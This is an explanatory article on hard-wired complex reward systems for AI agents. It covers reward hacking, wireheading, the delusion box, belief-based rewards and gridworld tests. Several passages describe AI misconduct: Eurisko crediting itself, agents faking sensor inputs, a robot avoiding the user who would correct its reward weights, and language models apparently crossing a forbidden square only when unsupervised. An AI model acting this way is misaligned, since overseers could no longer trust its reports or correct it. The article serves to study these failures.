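# Hard-wired complex reward systems for AI agents, and why they are difficult to build

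## What is a hard-wired complex reward system, and what is it meant to fix?

A hard-wired complex reward system directs an artificial agent, a program that chooses actions to score well on some measure. The designers write the measure themselves, build it from several parts, aim it at the outcome they want, and put it where the agent cannot change it. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Agents trained this way have a long record of collecting the reward without doing the intended job, and making the reward richer and better protected is one of the older proposed remedies.

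### How a reward trains an agent

A robot that cleans a flat can serve as an example. At every moment the flat is in some state, which includes where the dirt and furniture are, how much charge the robot's battery holds, and whether the vase on the shelf is whole. The robot cannot access this state directly. It receives an observation, such as a camera image and the readings of a dirt sensor and a bump sensor, which leaves out much of the state, including the dirt under the sofa. After each action the robot also receives a number, called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that computes this number, for instance one point for each piece of dirt that goes into the robot's bin.

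The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step from now and so on, and if γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 points now; with a γ of 0.99, it counts for about 0.90. A cleaning robot with a low discount factor therefore goes for the crumb in front of it and ignores the filthy kitchen down the hall.

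An agent cannot add up rewards it has not yet received, so many learning methods train a value function, or critic, alongside the policy to estimate the return expected from a given situation. Standing in the hallway outside the dirty kitchen earns nothing, but the hallway has a high value because the agent can earn points a few steps away. The designers write the reward function, while the agent learns the value function from experience and can get it wrong.

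The simplest reward for the cleaning robot would be a single point when the whole flat is clean. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward function that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse in this way, and that sparse rewards are hard to learn from. A new robot moving at random may never clean the whole flat, and so never receive the point it needs to learn from. Designers therefore tend to switch to a dense reward, which gives points along the way. According to Booth and colleagues, experts typically arrive at a dense reward by ad hoc trial and error.

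The switch can make spilling dirt more rewarding than finishing the job. Suppose the flat holds ten pieces of dirt, each takes four steps to find and suck up and earns one point, the run ends when the floor is clean, and γ is 0.99. Cleaning the flat then returns about 8 points. If the robot can also tip dirt back out of its bin, and tipping out one piece and sucking it up again takes four steps, repeating this forever returns about 24. A learning method that works properly will settle on the tipping, since it has three times the return. The designers can add a bonus for finishing, but it has to exceed 24 points before cleaning the flat has the higher return, and they wouldn't know to make it that large unless they had already thought of the trick.

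### Reward without the work

Something very similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. As most people understand the game, the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

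Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring high on the written reward function while failing at its purpose. The boat did not malfunction, and it earned every point within the rules. By its own account, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that points would reflect how well the boat raced. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the targets as a case of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress so that an agent learns faster. It uses the boat to show that such rewards can change which policy is best.

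OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's runs, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, rather than writing a longer reward by hand. It warned that a reward inferred from other games could also misfire, since an agent used to games where driving off the road has minor consequences might keep doing it where the consequences are serious.

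The cleaning robot could also change its score directly, for example by overwriting the memory cell that holds it. This is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the reward area of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever to activate it. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, would cross an electrified grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, which led to an early death. Reward tampering is the broader term for changing the reward function, its inputs or its output instead of doing the task.

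The classic case in software is Eurisko, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find new ideas in fields such as war games and circuit design, and it could modify these heuristics and invent others. Each heuristic had a number for its worth. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program made for itself, quickly rose to 999, close to the maximum, and that at first nobody could understand what it was doing so well. Closer monitoring showed that H59 "had learned how to cheat", as the journalist George Johnson put it in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984): whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

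On other nights the program changed the standard itself, rather than falsifying the record as H59 had. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's recollection of coming in to find Eurisko idle. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and had then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Lenat found tricks like H59's particularly hard to prevent, because heuristics with full access to the program's code also had access to any safeguard he added. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

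Eurisko was not a reinforcement learner in the modern sense, and two incidents in one old program show only that such failures can happen. Still, the boat and Eurisko clearly need different fixes. A better scoring rule would have kept the boat on course, but H59 would still have added its name to whatever scored well under that rule. Protected code stopped H59, but it would not have helped with the boat, which never touched the code that kept its score.

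### What the proposal claims

Three claims travel together under the name of a richer built-in reward, and they are easier to judge apart.

One is that the reward should have many parts. For the cleaning robot it might read

reward = 1 × dirt removed − 20 × objects broken − 0.1 × energy used

where each term is a reward component and the number in front of it is its weight. The added components deal with omissions: a rule that mentions only dirt puts no price on the vase. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on faked rewards in animals and machines, writes a parent's motives in the same form, with a weight of 1 on the parent's own happiness and 0.5 on that of each child, and then adds a brother, a spouse and a best friend.

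A further claim is that the reward's components should refer to the intended state of the world, such as a floor with no dirt on it, and not to the agent's observations. A robot rewarded for seeing no dirt in its camera image can succeed by facing a white wall. In practice, this means computing the reward from the agent's world model, its internal estimate of its surroundings. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) contrasts agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, and which may therefore hijack its source, with agents whose utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) assigns value to states of affairs. Yampolskiy describes the aim as encoding the goal itself instead of a proxy (a measurable stand-in), and concedes that how to do this is not obvious.

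"Hard-wired" means that the reward function should stay fixed while the agent learns, in a place where the agent cannot alter it. Lenat's protected layer is an early example. Yampolskiy expects a hidden or hard-wired reward function to work for systems below human level but to backfire in superintelligent ones, which might break the protection, reach the code through a third party, or pressure the designers. Even with a weak agent, hard-wiring protects only the program that computes the reward, not its inputs, so a robot that cannot change its reward function can still park in front of the white wall.

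Designers can adopt any of these features without the others. The CoastRunners agent was scored by a fixed rule that still rewarded a proxy. A robot's reward can have separate parts for a quiet dirt sensor, a quiet bump sensor and a full battery, all of which concern its instruments. A reward can also concern the world and have only one part. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro on a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. The machine could raise the count of wins it keeps in memory, but if its world model represents games and winning correctly, it will predict that doing so wins no games, and so it has no reason to do it. A reward about the world doesn't have to be fixed, either. In a scheme by Daniel Dewey, described in the same survey, the agent starts with a large pool of candidate utility functions and shifts weight among them as it observes its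 environment.

An objection to one claim may not apply to the others. For example, if nobody can find good weights, that is an argument against rewards with many parts, but it doesn't affect whether to lock the code.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, proposed an early version of a hard-wired complex reward system. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know how people could live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He did not trust laws like those Isaac Asimov imagined for robots. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant built-in values that reinforce some behaviour and discourage other behaviour.

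He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. Engineers would therefore train the recogniser rather than write it by hand, and hard-wire it by freezing it after training.

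Besides reading happiness from faces, Hibbard wanted machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to take those predictions as values. He warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine might then learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He offered as a model a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted the machine to value people wanting to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them, and to have no values in its own interest. In the column, Hibbard clearly asks for a reward that has several parts and is fixed in place, but it is less clear whether that reward refers to happy people or to the faces and voices by which a recogniser detects them.

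Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, took the reward to refer to the faces and voices. In a mailing-list message that Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers, he objected that a euphoria drug or enormous numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy such a reward. The design would appear to work until the AI had the power to make the mannequins. Hibbard replied that any intelligent mind builds a model of the world, and that the model would equate happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom and meaningful work. He compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows richer. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

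One weakness in the reply is that the 2001 design freezes the recogniser, so later learning goes into the world model. With a better model, the agent can predict more accurately what will trigger the recogniser, including mannequins, but it still has no reason to exclude them. The husband has no use for the tape recording because he values more than the sound. Adding health and wealth to the reward would help somewhat, but each needs a recogniser too.

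Yudkowsky later replaced the mannequins with a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is a different task from deciding which of them counts as a smile. Any program can establish that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but the training examples do not settle where the boundary of "smile" runs. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2 to the power 65,536 forms. Each way of sorting all those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so there are 2 to the power of that number of concepts, and a vast number of them agree on every example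 in any ordinary training set. If the examples are smiles on one side and frowns, cats, boats and cars on the other, a rule that admits the molecular smiley-face fits them exactly as well as a rule that excludes it. On Yudkowsky's account, people exclude it at once because they know what they want the machine to do, and the pictures do not contain that knowledge. For a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, someone might well count the Mona Lisa as a smile.

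The counting argument alone does not show that a recogniser will generalise badly. It applies to every learner that generalises from examples, and many of them generalise well because learning methods favour some boundaries over others. Yudkowsky grants that nearly everything depends on this inductive bias. However, a recogniser that succeeds on examples like those in its training set may still fail on objects unlike any of them. An agent rewarded through the recogniser has an incentive to produce such objects if they score higher.

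His other argument applies even if the recogniser agrees with Hibbard about every human face. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix a face in a permanent smile and manufacture copies. This objection is more damaging because making the recogniser more accurate would not answer it.

Hibbard eventually gave up the design on similar grounds. By 2008 he had changed the target from visible happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", which is much nearer to what people want. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledges that the AI would still maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He declared the smiley-face argument moot. Hibbard's experience is evidence against the idea that a reward is safe once it refers to the world, because a satisfied person is a state of the world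 that the agent can reach by changing the person.

Later versions keep different parts of the idea. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) computes utility from the agent's model of its environment and has the agent learn human values statistically, arguing that people cannot adequately describe their values in rules. The agent evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, which is meant to remove its incentive to alter people. Tomasik would also base rewards on beliefs about the world, but expects the content of those rewards to remain hard to specify, because even distinguishing humans from inanimate matter would take many common-sense principles. The AI researcher Yann LeCun includes a built-in cost module in his design for autonomous agents, and Steven Byrnes has studied the innate drives of animals as a template for such systems. Developers of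 language models now train them on several rewards at once, some of which come from a grader using a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer.

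## Can a reward depend on the state of the world instead of on a signal?

Suppose a robot can remove one unit of dust per step from a room that contains ten. After each step, it loses a point for every unit of dust its camera shows. If it cleans for ten steps, the camera shows nine units after the first step, eight after the second and none after the tenth, for a total of −45. If it instead covers the camera on the first step and then stands still, the camera shows no dust and the total is 0, which is 45 points more than the robot gets for cleaning the room.

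Suppose instead that the robot loses a point at each step for every unit of dust it believes is in the room. Covering the camera removes no dust, so a robot that understands this would still believe there were ten units at each of the ten steps, and would score −100. Cleaning still scores −45. The robot could also cover the camera first and then clean blind, but it would score −55 even if it never missed a spot, because it wasted a step. Cleaning with the camera uncovered is now the best of these plans.

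The wording changes only from "shows" to "believes", but most of the difficulty is in making the belief accurate and writing code that can read it.

### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau generalized the covered camera example in 2011 and called the result the delusion box. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the box as sitting between an agent and its environment. It transforms each observation from the environment, and the agent receives only the transformed version. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action, so it can let observations through unchanged or have the box display a perfect score forever.

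Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learner will use the box to give itself the maximum reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects to earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box has an expected reward of at least p per step, since it yields 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it has an expected reward of at most rp + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore certain to have the higher expected reward once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects to earn 0.8 without the box will switch by the time it is about 83 percent sure the box exists, and if the box does exist, exploring will raise its confidence above that level.

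Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about an agent that earns utility when its observations show that a goal has been reached, and about one that earns utility by predicting its next observation. They found an exception: a knowledge-seeking agent, which earns more utility from experiences it had considered less probable. Presumably, a box that runs the agent's own program would rarely surprise it. Hibbard notes that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

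In the same year Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learners will alter their environments to collect reward without doing what their designers intended. He proposed agents that value outcomes, which receive no reward number from outside and instead apply a utility function to the whole history of their interactions with the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward computed from the history can work in principle. The history records actions as well as observations, so the function can detect that the picture went blank just after the robot covered its lens. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function rewards only that way of acting.

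This success is limited, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because designers who knew the right moves could program them directly. Designers need a reward function that recognises a clean floor however the robot cleaned it, and such a function is awkward to write when its input is a long list of pictures and motor commands.

### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Hibbard split the job into two steps. In the first, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history. Out of all the programs that might describe the environment, it picks the program q with the highest value of

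P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where h is the history of actions and observations, P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that shrinks as the program gets longer. The agent thus prefers short explanations that fit. In the second step, it computes utility from the hidden states of the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

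Here z is one history of the hidden states, and the sum runs over all possible histories. If the robot's model gives a 90 percent chance that three units of dust remain and a 10 percent chance that five do, its reward is −(0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5), or −3.2, whatever the camera shows at that moment.

He tested the construction on paper with a tiny world of three on/off variables. The agent can read two of them, and at every step it bets on the third, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also overwrite its two readings with any values, which gives it a delusion box. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them breaks it. While the agent observes the two variables, it can work out the third. If it overwrites its readings, it has to extrapolate, and the deviations accumulate until its bets are little better than coin tosses,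 which earn 0.5 on average. The agent's model predicts this loss, and overwriting gains nothing because the bet is on the hidden variable, so the agent leaves its readings alone.

The result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because their agents computed utility from observations only. Hibbard's agent also uses its record of its own actions, which it needs in order to take into account that it has blinded itself.

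He acknowledges that this proves little, since he gives two examples and no theorem about a broad class of agents. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* limits the same reasoning to environments that contain some chance. In a perfectly predictable room, a robot could learn where dust settles, cover its camera and clean from memory without losing any reward. It would not gain any reward by covering the camera either, so this is not delusion, but the robot would never find out if its model was wrong.

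There is a broader reason to expect such an agent to keep observing, or at least not to benefit from looking away. A robot that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability cannot expect looking away to give it a more favorable estimate of the floor's state, because its current estimate already averages over everything it might see.

Tomasik reaches a similar position by considering animals. A taste for sugar is a very simple model of the world, and a convincing artificial sweetener satisfies it. An animal with a richer model knows that sweeteners exist, reads the label and concludes that the packet contains no sugar. Tomasik also argues that beliefs are harder to fake than sensations, because the brain has no wires from its control centres to its stored beliefs. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach. People can change their own beliefs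 indirectly, for example by joining a cult that they expect will convince them. For machines, he suggests separating the part that forms beliefs from the part that chooses actions, and preventing the agent from choosing actions that interfere with its beliefs.

### Finding dust in a learned model

Covering the camera scores −100 only if the robot's belief about the room is correct. If that belief is just a copy of its latest picture, the robot believes the room is clean as soon as the lens is covered, and covering scores 0 again. The model has to represent both the lens cap and the dust still in the room.

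Everitt and colleagues add that a belief only summarises what the agent has done and observed, so it cannot contain anything that the history gives no clue to. If designers train the model to predict future observations, the training encourages it to track dust only if the dust might show up in one. Dust under a sofa that nobody ever moves makes no difference to any picture, so a model trained on pictures may leave it out. A reward based on that model would then be calculated as if the floor under the sofa were clean.

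Even if the agent's beliefs are correct, the reward function must be able to locate the relevant ones in its model. Programmers who write the model by hand, as they can for chess, know what each variable represents, but a model that the agent learns has no labels. Hibbard proposes that designers supply specifications, such as text descriptions, images or sounds, which software then matches to structures in the learned model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the software must identify both John Smith and his health. Hibbard assumes that such matching algorithms are available and does not discuss how they work. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

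Matching the reward to the wrong part of the robot's model is worse than finding no match, because the robot can exploit the error. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based reward solves the problem of faked inputs only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can steer itself into beliefs that the function misinterprets. Suppose the matching code identifies dust as small grey things on a floor. The robot could then paint the dust brown and receive full reward, even though it knew what it had done. Yudkowsky's objection to the smile recogniser applies here almost unchanged. The recogniser now has better information because it works on the robot's model instead of the camera image, but somebody still has to define what counts as dust.

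The boundary also has to stay well defined when the agent's model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an ontology as the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. The paper's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as such, so the goal would no longer refer to anything in the model.

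De Blanc tries a repair on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two models that makes their predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. It starts from random guesses and improves them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched the two right-hand ends with near certainty and split the middle place of the new model about evenly between the two middle places of the old one. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would have hoped.

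The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see its ends, which determines the translation at the points that matter. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models. It also gives no guidance when a new model draws distinctions the designers never considered. A cleaning robot might learn that what it has been classifying as dust consists of crumbs, cat hair and glitter from a child's unfinished picture. The old and new models predict the same specks in the same places, and neither determines whether the robot should throw the glitter away.

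### Who decides what counts as cheating

A robot cannot learn from even a perfect model of the room that covering the camera is cheating. Suppose a box reads some sensors, applies a rule to the readings and puts out a voltage, which serves as the agent's reward signal. The box works properly throughout training, so the voltage always matches the rule. An agent trained with the box could have learned to seek either a high voltage or a high value under the original rule. Both aims fit every step of the training record, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent becomes able to rewire the box.

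Most people would call the rewiring wireheading. But if the designers had wanted the voltage to power some device, an agent that rewired the box to raise the voltage would be doing its job, and the original rule would only describe how the box happened to be wired. The wires and the agent's behaviour are the same in both cases, and only what the designers wanted differs. Whether a way of raising the reward is legitimate therefore depends on the designers' judgement, which they have to get into the agent somehow.

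The designers could write the rule into the agent directly, or have the agent infer the true aim from the rewards it has received. They could also show it cases in which the voltage and the rule disagree, for instance by temporarily unplugging the box and handing out the correct rewards themselves. But an agent that has learned to follow the rule may still feed it false readings, so the designers must again specify what the reward should depend on, first at the sensors and then in the world beyond them. Basing the reward on the dust the agent believes is present moves that specification much further out into the world, but someone must still decide which changes to a room count as cleaning.

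### Changing the function and faking its inputs

Everitt and colleagues treat changing the reward function and corrupting its inputs as separate problems that need different remedies. They set aside cases like the CoastRunners boat, which did neither. They illustrate both problems with a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid.

The robot's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there times one weight, plus the number of rocks there times another. Each weight is −1 or +1, and both start out wrong, so rocks earn points and diamonds do not. The robot can correct the weights by visiting the user's square. The grid also has two squares that flip a weight when the robot steps on them. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans well sets both weights to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

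The remedy is to judge every plan by the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent scores each future state with whatever function will be in place by then. In the dusty room, suppose the robot could rewrite its function at once to give 100 points per step regardless of dust. An ordinary agent would score ten steps of this plan at 1,000. A robot that uses its current function would score the plan at −100, because ten units of dust would stay on the floor for ten steps, so it cleans instead.

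This also works on the diamond robot, with a complication. If the robot takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the change. It leaves the weights alone, avoids the user, and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this problem by planning as though it will keep following its present reward function, whatever happens to the weights. It then has no reason to step on the weight squares or avoid the user, so the user can correct the reward function. However, such an agent won't protect its reward function from accidental changes, and because it plans only for its present task, it may put itself where it can't complete the next one.

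The proofs assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people can inspect the function, the agent may have a reason to change it after all, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.

Judging plans by the current reward function does not stop a robot from faking its inputs. In another version of the grid, the robot sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. The current function rewards these as if they were real, so a robot that judges plans by it will fill its view with fake diamonds and stand in the goal area. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's belief-based reward. The robot started with a clear view and can clear it again, so tracking where the real diamonds are helps make its model accurate.

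Combining the remedies creates a further problem, because a belief-based reward changes whenever the model does. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to keep its model as it is, even though it is supposed to learn. In theory, the agent loses this motive if it plans as though it will keep using its present model. All these results concern agents that maximise exactly the quantity their designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues leave the work of building practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible to later research.

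### Does it help to hide the reward function?

Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent system to defeat the seemingly simpler defence of locking its reward function away, either by getting round the lock or by putting pressure on its designers. He adds that an agent without access to its own reward function may be less capable than one that has it. He also doubts that a function that resets itself to its original form after a set number of steps would help, since an agent could make one temporary edit after another. Everitt and colleagues likewise doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

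Tomasik argues instead that a sophisticated agent would not choose to fake its reward. If it judges the option by its present values, it will foresee that faking the reward would stop it from pursuing them, so it will guard its utility function more carefully than most people guard theirs. Yampolskiy rejects this as a general answer and concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

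Yampolskiy and Tomasik disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. A dusty-room robot that stands to gain 1,000 points from rewriting its reward function has a strong reason to break whatever protects that function, while one that scores the same plan at −100 would not rewrite it even if it could. Yampolskiy's worries about hacking and pressure therefore apply strongly to an agent that pursues the reward signal, but much less to one that judges plans by its current function. Tomasik does not promise that developers will end up with the second kind. He calls his argument speculative, mentions having heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves, and allows that an agent might corrupt its goals by accident, through a bad update to its beliefs or a poorly considered change to its own code.

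Locking the reward function has a drawback even when the agent is well behaved, because it also prevents corrections. If nobody could change the diamond robot's wrong weights, it would go on collecting rocks forever. The reward function may also need adjusting when the agent's model changes. Yampolskiy points out that a clever agent might deliberately change its ontology to disable part of its reward, without touching the protected code. Tomasik concedes that the modules for belief and utility cannot stay fixed indefinitely if the system is to get smarter. He would have the old modules evaluate every proposed change, which is much less strict than hard-wiring.

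### Tests in small grid worlds

Experiments on these questions have mostly used very simple environments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of them on grids of at most ten squares by ten, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each has a reward function and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. One environment poses the same problem as the dusty room. The agent has to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make all of them look watered.

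Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward well, but they did badly on the hidden measure in the environments where it differs from the reward. Leike and colleagues were not surprised, since the agents had no built-in mechanism for such problems. They grant that judging an agent by a function it cannot observe may seem unfair, but reply that real designers will often leave part of what they want out of the reward.

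In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran the grids with language models, which, unlike A2C and Rainbow, start with knowledge of what tomatoes are and why people water them. They turned each grid into text and gave it to four models, along with the symbol for the agent, the four possible moves and up to four steps of history. They evaluated each model over 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, from five random seeds. The average scores for tomato watering were as follows.

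| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observations. Three of the four models did spend time in a state where the plants looked better watered than they were, but the numbers don't show why. The prompts mentioned neither a reward nor a task, so the models were very unlikely to have been trying to earn points, and all four watered few plants by the hidden measure.

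A good hidden score can also mislead. In a grid that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose.

Some of the trouble arose because the standard prompt didn't state the intended task. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns its visible reward by crossing arrow squares in the right direction. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 with the standard prompt and 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without that instruction.

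The training experiments are better evidence about reward because the models learned from it. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of another model, Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids, but not the tomato grid. Before training, all of them scored close to the minimum. In the boat race, the two largest learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. This earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, whereas full laps would have earned about 50. A longer memory, finer-grained credit for single steps, and prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this kind of failure in the grids where Çağatan and Zhao tried them.

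The grid with the absent supervisor is the most directly relevant to the difference between signals and states. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the visible reward deducts points for stepping on it only when the supervisor is present. The hidden performance function deducts them every time. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop that run before it settled.

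Those two numbers suggest that the model learned to take the long way when supervised and to cross otherwise. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the visible scores for this grid as 47 for crossing unsupervised, 17 for crossing under supervision and 41 for the long way round, so the visible reward penalises crossing only when the supervisor is there. An agent that always crossed would average 32. To reach 40, an agent must often take the long way when supervised. If it also crosses whenever the supervisor is away, it would show a gap of 15 points.

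Gallego ran newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on similar grids without training them. After every three attempts, the model reviewed the results and wrote rules for its next round. With a fixed prompt and no review, Claude's median hidden score in the boat race was 20, the best possible. When it reviewed its visible rewards, the median fell to −10, though over only three random seeds. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it looks more like the model wrote itself bad rules.

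When Gallego added a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, Claude's median went back to 20. In a grid where the quickest route pushes a box permanently into a corner, the warning raised the median from 35 to 43, while the visible reward fell from 45 to 43. Gallego computed the warnings from the hidden performance function. Outside a grid, a person or a monitoring program would have to supply them, and Gallego argues that recognising a harmful step is easier than writing down in advance the rule it breaks.

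## Can several aims be put into one number?

Even if a cleaning robot could recognise dust, broken objects and wasted energy without error, its designers would still have to decide how much dust a vase is worth. They usually settle this with a weighted sum of the reward components, r₁ to rₙ:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights act as exchange rates between the aims. The cleaning robot's weights are 1 for each piece of dirt, −20 for each breakage and −0.1 for each unit of energy. It therefore gains by knocking over a vase if that lets it clean up more than 20 extra pieces of dirt, and by spending fewer than ten units of energy on a single piece. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling every weight leaves the robot's best behaviour unchanged.

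Some published rewards imply trade-offs that look alarming. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list a driving reward from 2019 that gives up to 1 point per step for speed and 0.5 for overtaking another car, and deducts 10 for a collision. A car can therefore make up for a collision by overtaking twenty cars or by driving at top speed for ten steps.

Designers can also choose a component's weight by working out what that component could outweigh. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for language-model agents that search for information before answering a question. Each answer gets an accuracy score between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a bonus, also between 0 and 1, for progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one, however good the search behind the wrong one was. But a better search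 can outweigh a smaller difference in accuracy. An accuracy of 0.5 after a perfect search scores 0.75, which beats an accuracy of 0.7 after a useless search. The researchers chose 0.25 after testing several weights on saved runs to see how often such reversals happened. A weight has the same effect only while the components keep their scales, and some methods of training language models rescale rewards as training proceeds.

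### When a crash pays for itself

Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. If it crashes once every 101 kilometres, it gains a net 1 point over that distance. A parked car gains nothing, so the crashing car gets the higher reward.

A larger crash penalty is the obvious fix, but it can prevent the car from learning to drive. Designers who want the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres between crashes should deduct 500,000 points per crash. With that penalty, a car that is just learning might crash every kilometre, and the easiest way for it to improve its score would be to stop moving. It would then gain no more driving experience and never become good enough to make driving worthwhile.

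For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied the rewards used in ten of them in depth, mostly by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted sum of rewards, or return, for two simple trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Knox shows how easily this happens with an example in which a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 point for crashing. Its return is 3, while the parked car's is 0.

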